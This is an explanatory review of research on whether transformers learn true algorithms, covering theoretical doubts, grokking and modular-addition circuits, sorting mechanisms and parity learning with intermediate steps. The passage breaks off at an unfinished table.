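# What Experiments Show About Transformers Learning Algorithms, from Arithmetic to Decision Transformers and Foundation Models

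## What it means to learn an algorithm, and why transformers were doubted

An algorithm is a finite list of steps that gives the right answer for every valid input, whatever its size. The long addition taught in schools, for example, works on numbers with two digits or two thousand. A transformer is a type of neural network that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017 and that underlies most current large language models. Engineers choose its architecture but don't write a procedure for addition or sorting into it. An automatic training process adjusts its weights, which may number in the billions, until its outputs match a set of examples. Since the late 2010s, researchers have argued over whether such training can produce weights that carry out an algorithm, or only weights that reproduce its outputs on the examples.

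### How a transformer computes and trains

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, digits or other symbols. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feedforward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

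In the attention step, every position i computes three vectors from its current one: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The output at position i is a weighted average of the values:

zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ)

The softmax function computes the weights aᵢⱼ by turning the scores for how well a query matches each key into positive numbers that sum to one. If one key scores 2 and all the others score 0, the matching token gets 79 percent of the weight among three tokens, but only 7 percent among a hundred. This dilution matters for several arguments below. In GPT-type models, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so that the network can learn to predict what comes next.

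A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, and it yields a probability for every possible next token. To produce longer text, the system picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the network again. A model can therefore generate intermediate steps as tokens and use them as input before answering. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought.

During training, the network predicts each next token in a large set of sequences. The loss measures how little probability the network gave to the tokens that followed. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change with each weight, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. The loss depends only on the predictions, so two sets of weights that predict the training data equally well have the same loss, even if only one of them carries out an algorithm. *Formal Algorithms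 for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes the architecture and its training in full mathematical detail.

### Terms from reinforcement learning

Transformers can also train on records of behavior. The terms for describing these records come from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn to act well. A policy is a rule that selects an action in each state. After each action, the environment produces a new state and a number called the reward. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards from one episode. The return is the sum of the rewards, and the return-to-go at a given step is the sum from that step to the end. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses this plain sum, while many other works, including *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), multiply later rewards by a discount factor.

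In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has only a fixed set of recorded trajectories and cannot try anything out. Behavior cloning is the simplest approach: supervised training to copy the recorded action in each recorded state. Dynamic programming instead computes the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it:

V(s) = the maximum over actions a of [r(s, a) + V(s′)], where s′ is the next state

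In a corridor where a walker loses one point per step until it reaches the exit, the cell beside the exit has value −1, the cell before it −2, and so on. Behavior cloning on records of aimless walks produces a policy that also walks aimlessly, but dynamic programming can find the shortest route from the same records if they contain the necessary steps.

### Three questions

A transformer has learned an algorithm if it meets three separate conditions. First, there must be weights with which the network computes the algorithm (expressivity). Second, training must find such weights with a feasible amount of data and computation (learnability). Third, the trained network must still give right answers on valid inputs unlike those it trained on, especially longer ones. Success on longer inputs is called length generalization.

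A perfect test score does not settle the last question if the test inputs are the same length as the training inputs. Suppose a network is trained and tested on reversing three-bit strings, of which there are only eight. It could get a perfect score with a method that reverses strings of any length, by storing eight answers in a lookup table, or by swapping the first and last bits and leaving the middle one alone.

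| Input | Reversal | Lookup table for three bits | Swap of first and last bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 110 | 011 | 011 | 011 |
| 0011 | 1100 | no entry | 1010 |
| 0110 | 0110 | no entry | 0110 |

All three procedures score 100 percent at three bits. At four bits the table is useless, and the swap is right only when the two middle bits agree, which is half the time. At ten bits the swap is right on one string in sixteen. The swap is a shortcut, meaning a learned rule that gives right answers on the training distribution but fails on other valid inputs. Training on longer strings rules out a complete lookup table, since there are about 10¹⁵ strings of fifty bits, but it does not rule out shortcuts.

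In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) examined all three questions in one network, BERT, a transformer that reads a whole text at once. Each problem gives facts about a person called Alice, rules such as "If smart, evil", and a query that may or may not follow from them. The researchers first set BERT's weights by hand so that each layer after the first performed one step of forward chaining, applying every rule whose conditions already held. With those weights, BERT solved every problem that needed ten steps or fewer.

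They then trained the same architecture on several hundred thousand examples. They generated problems in two ways. The rules-first method drew facts and rules at random and worked out the answers, while the answers-first method fixed the answers and drew facts and rules to fit. Either method could generate any problem in the space. A model trained on rules-first problems scored 95.5 percent on new rules-first problems of six steps, but 57.3 percent on answers-first problems of the same depth, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Training on both kinds restored high scores on both. A slight change to the answers-first method then lowered accuracy on six-step problems to 55.2 percent.

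BERT had learned statistical regularities instead of the logic. Extra rules can make more statements provable but never fewer, so the number of rules alone predicts the answer better than chance. The training data covered the whole problem space, so longer inputs or new words did not cause the failure. The experiment does not cover models that write out their steps, because BERT answered in a single forward pass.

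The more common test is whether a model still works on sequences longer than those in training. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) treats this as the measure of whether a model has learned the true algorithm, because algorithms usually apply to sequences of any length. Even for copying a string, results depend on the set-up. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) reported that standard transformers fail to copy strings longer than those in training. The 2024 paper found that transformers can copy longer strings and used copying as a building block for other algorithms, though it did not claim to cover every algorithmic task.

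*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models to copy random strings of up to 50 symbols. Accuracy stayed near 100 percent on short strings and fell abruptly past a threshold that differed from model to model. The paper attributes the drop to a limit on which outputs a given transformer can produce, which would be a failure of expressivity. But a model that had learned a shortcut fitted to short strings could show a similar drop.

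### Algorithmic capture

Accuracy often decays somewhat as inputs grow, even in models that seem to have the right method. *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (Davidovich and Ringel, 2026) therefore proposes a definition based on how much extra training a model needs for larger problems. A transformer captures a task if, for every sufficiently small error rate δ, there are fixed numbers T₀, P₀ and C₀ that meet the following condition for every problem size T from T₀ upward. After the model is trained on P₀ examples of size up to T₀ and fine-tuned on C₀ log(T/T₀) further examples of size up to T, its error rate at size T is below δ.

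On this schedule, going from size 10 to size 100 requires as many extra examples as going from 100 to 1,000. Davidovich and Ringel allow some extra training because attention dilutes in longer inputs, so even a correct method may need recalibration. They exclude amounts of extra data that grow as a power of T, because a model given that much might be relearning the task at each size.

In their experiments, transformers captured sorting and the induction task, in which the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and outputs the token that followed it. They also captured three-token string matching, though only on average across training runs. They did not capture shortest paths, minimum cuts in a graph, or parsing a formal grammar. Even 40-layer networks failed on the two graph problems.

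Davidovich and Ringel also argue that transformers have a bias toward algorithms of low complexity. Infinitely wide transformers can express practically any function, but the paper shows that a computer can approximate the predictions of a trained network of this kind in a number of steps that grows roughly as T³. If the network has learned a task, that approximation is itself an algorithm for the task. These transformers therefore cannot learn a task if no algorithm can solve it that fast on most inputs. Under a further assumption about how closely finite networks follow infinite ones, the bound falls to roughly T².

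This is an upper bound, and it does not rank the tasks within it. It explains the failure on grammar parsing but not the failures on shortest paths and minimum cuts, which lie within the bound. Something else must have kept the models from learning those two tasks. The analysis also does not cover chain of thought.

### Doubt 1: expressivity results say nothing about training

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and a system is Turing complete if it can simulate every such machine. In *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) proved that transformers are Turing complete. Their proof constructs suitable weights and assumes numbers of unlimited precision, as many output tokens as the computation needs, and hard attention, which puts all the weight on the best-matching position. The transformer also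 needs information about position. Without it, the output depends only on the proportions of the symbols, so "ab" and "abab" produce the same output. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló note that Turing completeness does not ensure that a network can learn algorithms in practice.

In 2022, Wei, Chen and Ma tried to narrow the gap in *Statistically Meaningful Approximation* by requiring both that good weights exist and that the weights that best fit a finite sample also do well on new data. They proved that transformers can meet this standard for Turing machines with a bounded running time, and that the number of examples needed grows only with a power of the logarithm of that time. The paper left open whether gradient descent finds the best-fitting weights.

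Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, also required length generalization. They found that with a fixed vocabulary and standard ways of encoding position, even transformers that write a chain of thought can be expected to generalize only on problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of constant depth can solve. These transformers regain the full power of a Turing machine if the vocabulary can grow with the problem, so that every memory cell has its own marker token. Both results assume an idealized form of training.

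### Doubt 2: some simple targets give gradient descent almost no signal

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks to output whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. A network with one hidden layer can represent every such function, yet at around 30 bits the trained networks did no better than guessing. For d bits there are 2ᵈ possible subsets, and any two of their functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the gradient is almost the same whichever subset is the target. Its variance across targets is at most G²/2ᵈ, where G measures how sensitive the outputs are to the weights and 2ᵈ is about a billion at 30 bits.

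The bound holds for any architecture and network size, but it depends on the subset being unknown. A suitable recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time, can learn the parity of all the bits. The argument also does not apply to a single known target such as sorting, because that target does not have to be picked out from a huge family of uncorrelated functions.

### Doubt 3: a fixed number of layers caps serial computation

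A network with 12 layers can perform about 12 dependent steps in one forward pass. If an algorithm needs more, the network must find a more parallel method or fail. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) first made this intuition mathematically explicit. It showed that, for hard attention, fixing a small share of the input symbols can control where each layer attends, so that the output depends on only a bounded number of the remaining symbols, however long the input. Such a network cannot decide whether a long bit string has an even number of ones, or whether the brackets in a long sequence match.

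The result for ordinary softmax attention is weaker. Changing one symbol in an input of length n shifts the final vector by an amount proportional to 1/n, so the network cannot keep assigning high probability to the right answer as inputs grow. Hahn could not rule out that it still favors the right answer by a tiny margin, and explains that an equally strong proof for softmax would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

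These theorems have two limits that matter for the experiments. First, they apply to inputs of unbounded length. For any maximum length, some transformer can produce the correct answer for every input, though its layers, heads or weights may have to grow with that maximum. Second, they apply to a single forward pass. Pérez and colleagues allowed unlimited output tokens, so their theorem does not conflict with Hahn's.

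### Doubt 4: networks interpolate and do not extrapolate

This doubt is older than the transformer. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Deep Learning* (2018), based it on experiments from 1997, in which small networks learned to copy a binary number from input to output. Trained only on even numbers, the networks copied new even numbers correctly but failed on all the odd ones. For 15 (1111 in binary), for example, they gave 14 (1110), with a last bit of 0, as it had always been in training.

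*Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) replied that the task is surprisingly easy for models whose structure connects distant regions of the input space. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) then showed that the predictions of ordinary feedforward networks soon become linear along any direction from the origin outside the training range. These networks therefore fail to extrapolate quadratic and cosine functions, and they recover a linear function only if the training data vary in every direction. Marcus's even numbers don't meet that condition because one input never changes. Xu and colleagues also found that graph neural networks can extrapolate on tasks such as shortest paths if their architecture includes the right nonlinear operation.

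The terms are in dispute. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reviews the counterargument that nearly all practical predictions on high-dimensional data are already extrapolations. If so, the doubt needs to be more specific, such as whether accuracy holds as inputs get longer.

### Doubt 5: training may not find procedures such as search, or store new concepts from few examples

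Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised this doubt in a post from the era of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and said he had very low confidence in it. One of his examples was tree search, in which a program explores possible moves and replies before choosing a move. Game-playing systems did this because engineers had programmed them to. Byrnes considered it a big "if" whether training would lead a generic network to the same procedure, and guessed that one that did find it might run it a million times less efficiently than purpose-built code. He softened the claim after a commenter pointed to networks that plan over trees of their own.

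The post's other main point was about learning concepts. Byrnes expected a successor of GPT-3 to use a term like "quantum capacitance" properly after training on many texts that contain it, but doubted that one good explanation in the training data would be enough. This doubt was about lasting changes to the weights, but Byrnes accepted that a model can adapt quickly to the text in its input without changing its weights, which is now called in-context learning. In 2023 Byrnes added a note warning readers not to assume that the author still agrees with all or even most of the post.

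## Modular addition and sorting: algorithms read from the weights

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In general, a + b mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. There are only p² possible input pairs for a given p, so researchers can test a network on all of them. The task became the standard example of recovering an algorithm from a trained network's weights.

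### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers (two layers, about 400,000 weights) to fill in the tables of operations such as addition, subtraction and division modulo 97. Each number was a separate arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn how the numbers relate, such as that 12 comes after 11, only from the equations. The researchers trained on a random share of the equations and tested on the rest.

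In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained on half of the division equations. Accuracy on those equations came close to 100 percent in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to reach the same level. They named this delayed generalization grokking.

The delay depends on the amount of data. With larger training sets, the two accuracy curves rose roughly together. For the composition of permutations of five objects, when 25 to 30 percent of the table was used for training, removing one percent of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent. On one operation, x³ + xy² + y, the network did not generalize within the allowed number of steps even when trained on 95 percent of the table. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, more than halved the data needed to generalize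 compared with most other settings.

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) later produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. So the delay is not specific to arithmetic, and networks can learn arithmetic without it. In the original experiment, Power and colleagues also found a hint of what the networks had learned. When they plotted the weights of a network trained on modular addition, the numbers lay around a circle.

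### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the whole procedure in a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it generalized after about 10,000 passes through the data. The procedure has four steps:

1. The initial vectors for a and b contain the sines and cosines of the angles wₖa and wₖb, where wₖ = 2πk/p. This places the numbers on a circle. The frequency k is the number of times they go around it in counting from 0 to p.
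2. The attention and feedforward layers add the two angles with the identities cos(wₖ(a+b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb) and sin(wₖ(a+b)) = sin(wₖa)cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa)sin(wₖb).
3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(wₖ(a+b−c)). This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. The network adds up these scores over several frequencies and outputs the candidate with the highest total.

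Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2. At frequency 1, each unit is a turn of 51.4 degrees, so 5 lies at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7 degrees. Their cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, and their sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2. The scores for all seven candidates are:

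| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Each frequency alone gives the right answer the highest score, but by only 0.38. The runners-up differ between frequencies, so their scores cancel out when the frequencies are added together, and the lead grows to 3.5. Adding frequencies matters more when the modulus is larger. With a modulus of 113, frequency 1 alone would give a lead of only 0.0015.

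The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) explained why so few are enough in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They proved that randomly chosen frequencies give the correct answer a clear lead with high probability if their number grows in proportion to the logarithm of the modulus. In their trained networks, the number of frequencies grew at the same rate.

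### Testing the explanation

To test whether the network uses the wave patterns in its weights, Nanda and colleagues ran ablations, removing or replacing parts of the computation and measuring the effect. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the output scores raised the loss sharply. Removing any other frequency did no harm, and keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70 percent.

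They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the feedforward layer with simple trigonometric formulas. Accuracy did not change, and the loss rose by 3 percent. If the network uses the proposed algorithm, only ten directions in that layer's output should matter, a sine and a cosine for each of the five key frequencies. Keeping only those ten halved the loss. Deleting only those ten raised it to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability. These directions were therefore necessary and sufficient for the network's performance.

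Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it earlier in training. They measured how well the network did with only the key frequencies, and how well it did on the training data without them. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized the training pairs and did not use the key frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, the trigonometric mechanism grew steadily while the test loss stayed flat. The sudden fall in test loss came only in the next 4,600 passes, as weight decay removed the memorized solution.

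*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, describes grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one. Both fit the training data, but the generalizing circuit does so more efficiently, so weight decay favors it. The networks of Nanda and colleagues grokked only with weight decay or another form of regularization. The division run had no weight decay, but Power and colleagues found that noise in training also helps generalization, and training on small random batches adds some noise.

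Chance largely determines which frequencies a network learns. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler network, without attention, that adds modulo 23. Each of its 512 neurons starts as a random mixture of all 11 possible frequencies. The frequency that begins with the largest weights, and with the closest match between the neuron's input and output weights, grows fastest and takes over the neuron. A single neuron's score is noisy, but most of the noise cancels when the network adds the scores of many neurons.

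Their experiments also show that the memorized solution is narrow. Early in training, the network correctly answered test pairs that were training pairs in reverse order, such as 8 + 3 when 3 + 8 was in the training set, but it failed completely on pairs that were new in both orders.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the procedure above the Clock and reported that very similar networks can learn a different one. They trained one transformer with ordinary attention and another with constant attention, which always gives both numbers the same weight. Of the two, only ordinary attention can multiply values from a by values from b, as the Clock requires.

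The constant-attention network averaged the two points on the circle instead. The midpoint lies on a line through the center, and all pairs with the same sum share that line. The line's angle is half of the summed angle, so the network still has to double it. The feedforward layer can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Zhong and colleagues called this procedure the Pizza, because each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc. Its output scores are:

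score(c) = |cos(wₖ(a−b)/2)| · cos(wₖ(a+b−c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first is a weakness because it shrinks toward zero when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, which puts their midpoint near the center. For 5 + 2 modulo 7, the first factor is 0.22 at frequency 1 but 0.90 at frequency 2, so a network that combines frequencies can compensate. When Zhong and colleagues cut the constant-attention network down to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8 percent, compared with 91.4 percent for three circles.

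With a single circle left in place, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the output scores, compared with about 75 percent for the Clock formula. Zhong and colleagues then blended the two kinds of attention in varying proportions. The networks switched from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers they trained arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the paper did not explain in detail.

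McCracken and colleagues later disputed that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. They treat both as versions of one abstract procedure, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only positive whole number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a rough group of candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share.

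In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained networks and examined the original models that Zhong and colleagues released. They found that the values entering the first layer of neurons formed the same disc in both types, and concluded that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

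The answer depends partly on how much detail one expects in a description of an algorithm. Both sides agree that these networks turn numbers into angles at a few frequencies and add up the evidence from each, but they disagree about the step in between. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the angle-doubling step by listing the layer's output for every input, which establishes what the layer computes but not how its weights compute it.

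### More general ways to read an algorithm

An analysis like Nanda and colleagues' takes a lot of manual work and can fail if the researcher looks for the pattern in the wrong form. In modular multiplication, for instance, earlier researchers had found a mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this mixture came from the way they had numbered the inputs. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one suitable base, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, and their product is 3⁶ = 1. When the inputs are numbered by their exponents, the apparent difference from modular addition disappears.

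*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that rewrites a trained transformer as a program without assuming a particular algorithm. The program is in RASP, a family of programming languages that can express transformer computations. The method then uses interventions to find a small part of the program that is enough to produce the transformer's behavior. It often recovered short, readable programs from small transformers that handled longer inputs correctly.

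Another approach is to restrict the architecture before training, so that the finished network converts directly into Python code. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained such networks on nine tasks. One task was to replace every symbol in a list with the number of times it occurred. One program scored 100 percent on a random test set, but a verification tool found that it output six instead of seven for a list of seven 4s. The code showed that the program had counted seven correctly but had no label for it, because no training example had required that answer.

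A second network with the same settings was wrong on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs, all of which contained a symbol that occurred six or seven times. Lee and colleagues added training examples with larger counts and retrained five networks, and all five were then right on every input. The failures occurred at lengths the networks had trained on, so a perfect score on a random sample does not guarantee correctness even at those lengths.

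### Two ways to sort a list

Inputs to a network that adds modulo 113 are always the same length, so modular addition does not test length generalization, but sorting does. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained transformers to read 16 different whole numbers, drawn from a range such as 1 to 256 and listed in random order, and write them from smallest to largest. After writing each number, the model has to find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it just wrote.

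Gatmiry and colleagues gave the models two attention layers, although one is enough for this task. Each layer had one head, meaning a single attention computation, whereas transformers usually run several side by side. The models received no information about token positions, because a model that depends on absolute positions cannot handle positions it never saw in training.

The trained models sorted lists of 16 perfectly. When Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second attention layer, some models still sorted perfectly, while others got almost no list right. Removing the first layer made every model fail. The researchers called solutions that need only the first layer "single-stage" and solutions that need both layers "two-stage". All the models had seen the same training data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

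The two-stage models stayed almost perfect on longer lists, unlike the single-stage models. These models had no extra training on longer lists, so this is a stricter test than the one Davidovich and Ringel used when they found that transformers capture sorting.

The explanation lies in the gaps between neighboring numbers in the sorted list. If a list holds K different numbers between 1 and N, the average gap is (N+1)/(K+1), and the expected share of gaps equal to 1 is K/N. For numbers up to 256, the values are:

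| Numbers in the list | Average gap | Share of gaps equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% |

Long lists therefore have many numbers close together in value, and a model can do well on nearly all 16-number lists without handling such numbers reliably. In single-stage models, attention spreads over several numbers just above the current one, and the later parts of the network seem to select among them. This works when there are few close candidates.

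To separate the effect of crowding from that of length, Gatmiry and colleagues tested lists of consecutive integers in scrambled order, keeping them at the training length. Single-stage models could not sort these lists reliably. Among models trained on 32 numbers, two-stage models placed every number correctly, while single-stage models placed 89 percent correctly. Such a list is expected about once in 10³⁹ training lists, so it has practically no effect on the training score.

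Two-stage models perform better because their layers divide the work by gap size. When Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second attention layer, most of these models still predicted perfectly where the gap was 1, though they could no longer sort whole lists. The researchers also redirected one attention layer to a wrong number and checked whether the model then output that number. At a gap of 1, redirecting either layer could change the output, at rates that varied between models. By a gap of 20, redirecting the second layer worked nearly every time, while redirecting the first layer's direct path to the output almost never did.

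The first layer also seems to narrow the search for the second. When the researchers forced the first layer's attention onto a larger number, the second layer's strongest attention usually fell between the current number and that one, as if the first layer had set an upper limit. The first layer of two-stage models also stays more focused on long lists, which reduces the dilution of softmax attention as inputs grow. At eight times the training length, it gave noticeable weight to 3.1 numbers on average, compared with 8.7 in single-stage models.

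### What decides which solution a model learns

Gatmiry and colleagues could control which solution the models learned by changing the size of the starting weights. With equal scales in both layers, 26 percent of models became two-stage. When they raised the second layer's scale from 0.01 to 0.013, all 100 models became two-stage, but none did when they raised the first layer's scale to 0.012 instead. A plausible reason is that larger starting weights produce larger gradients, so the layer that has them learns first. If that is the first layer, it may solve the task before training pushes the second to contribute.

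Task difficulty also matters. Nearly all models were single-stage with numbers up to 64, but most were two-stage with numbers up to 512. Wider models, which can tell more numbers apart within one layer, were more often single-stage.

Single-stage models with two heads per layer also sorted longer lists correctly, so the failure on longer lists is specific to single-stage models with one head per layer. The two-stage solution is not a complete sorting algorithm. Every model failed abruptly when the gap between two neighboring numbers was large enough, and training on longer lists, where large gaps are rarer, lowered the gap size at which they failed. Two-stage models extend to longer lists because those lists contain more of the small gaps they handle well.

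### Finding the minimum reverses the pattern

When the task was to output only the smallest number in a list, some models with the same architecture again relied on both attention layers and others on one. This time, the models that relied on one layer did better on longer lists. Those that relied on both failed when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow.

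Single-stage models had a different weakness, repeated numbers. Suppose the minimum has attention score s₁ and n copies of the next smallest number each have score s₂. The minimum gets more weight than all the copies together only if s₁ − s₂ > log n, so more copies require a larger gap between the scores. A second layer may help, but in these tests crowding near the minimum mattered more for longer lists. A third task was making change by always taking the largest coin that fits. As in sorting, models that relied more on the second layer tended to generalize better, though the link was weaker.

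In these experiments, the solution that used fewer layers generalized better for finding a minimum but worse for sorting. Researchers often expect training to favor simple solutions and simple solutions to generalize better, and the sorting result does not fit the second expectation. Accuracy at the training length did not distinguish the two kinds of model. A better predictor of generalization was which inputs a solution got wrong and whether those inputs became more common as lists grew.

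## Parity and permutation tracking: tasks that need intermediate steps

In some tasks, the answer depends on a state that can change with each new symbol in the input. The simplest example is parity, which is whether a string of bits has an odd or an even number of ones. A person can read the string from left to right and remember only the answer so far, which flips at every 1. For 1101, the running answers are odd, even, even, odd.

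In permutation tracking, the state is an arrangement of objects, and each input symbol rearranges them. If five objects start in the order ABCDE, swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 gives BCADE. The same two swaps in the opposite order give CABDE. Five objects have 120 arrangements, so a random guess is right 0.83 percent of the time. Mathematicians call the set of 120 rearrangements S₅.

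The two tasks are hard for different reasons. Parity is hard to learn when the learner does not know which bits matter, even though weights that compute it exist. A transformer with any fixed number of layers probably cannot track the order of five objects in one forward pass once the input is long enough.

### Why final answers reveal so little about parity

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that the gradient barely depends on which bits count toward the parity, and an example with three bits shows why. Suppose that only bits 1 and 3 count, and that the learner sees only strings and answers. The table shows on how many of the eight possible inputs various simple rules match this target, and on how many they match an easier one, the majority value of the three bits.

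| Rule | Parity of bits 1 and 3 | Majority of all three bits |
|---|---|---|
| Bit 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Bit 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Bit 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Parity of bits 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Parity of bits 2 and 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Parity of bits 1 and 3 | 8 | 4 |

When parity depends on several bits, changing any one of them flips the label. Over all inputs, a 1 in any position, relevant or not, occurs equally often with "odd" and "even", so checking bits one at a time can't identify the relevant ones. Only a feature that combines exactly the right bits correlates with the label, and if 32 of 64 bits are relevant, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets. Majority is easier to learn because every bit agrees with the label more often than not, so gradient descent can raise the weight on each bit separately.

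The difficulty of learning parity comes from the training method. Kim and Suzuki (2024) note in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that Gaussian elimination, a standard way to solve simultaneous equations, can find the subset of bits that determines the parity from a number of examples proportional to the string's length. The impossibility proofs also assume that the gradients contain tiny errors of the most damaging kind. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that gradient descent on small batches can learn parities in polynomial time from a specially constructed starting point. Ordinary training starts from random weights, so this exception has little bearing on it.

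### Learning parity from worked steps

Labels for intermediate results can help networks learn parity. In an early experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave networks several images at once, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and asked for the parity of the slopes. Networks trained only on the final answer learned slowly, and made no progress once there were enough images. Networks that were also given the slope of each line did much better after 2,500 training steps than the others did after 20,000.

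*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) applied the idea to models that write out their steps. The relevant bits are arranged in a tree. The first steps give the parity of pairs of bits, the next steps combine pairs of those results, and so on up to the answer. If the relevant bits are 1, 0, 1, 1, the two pairs give 1 and 0, which combine to 1, or odd. During training, the model predicts each result with the correct earlier results in its input, which is called teacher forcing. At test time, it must use its own earlier results.

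Each intermediate step depends on only two earlier values. Among 64 bits there are 2,016 pairs, so the right pair is far easier to find than the right subset of 32. Wies and colleagues proved that a simple recurrent network trained with intermediate labels can learn the task in a number of training steps that grows polynomially with the length of the string. Without those labels, the number grows exponentially. They also showed that the final error rate is at most the sum of the error rates of the intermediate steps. If each of 31 steps is wrong 0.1 percent of the time, the answer is wrong at most 3.1 percent of the time.

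The proof covers recurrent networks, but Wies and colleagues also trained a transformer the size of BERT. It easily learned the parity of a hidden half of 32 bits when given intermediate labels, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million training steps.

Their theory extends to every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, as long as the training data include enough intermediate results. This is a strong result about learnability, but those intermediate results contain much of the solution, because whoever writes them must already know which bits affect the answer. The model learns to carry out a procedure from worked examples rather than discovering it.

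Kim and Suzuki proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer. They wrote the bits as +1 and −1 and fixed the feedforward network so that it turns the average of two bits into their product. An average of 0 means the bits differ and gives −1, while an average of 1 or −1 gives +1. The transformer only had to learn which two positions to attend to at each step. It starts by attending to all positions equally. The first gradient is clearly larger for the weights of the two correct positions than for the others, so with teacher forcing, a single large update is enough to learn any subset.

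Without teacher forcing, early mistakes spoil all the later steps. Kim and Suzuki dealt with this by adding a filter that blanks out later steps until the earlier ones give useful results. The model then learns one level of the tree per update, so it needs five updates for 32 relevant bits.

They compared four versions of this transformer on 64-bit strings:

| Training | Result with 32 relevant bits |
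|---|---|
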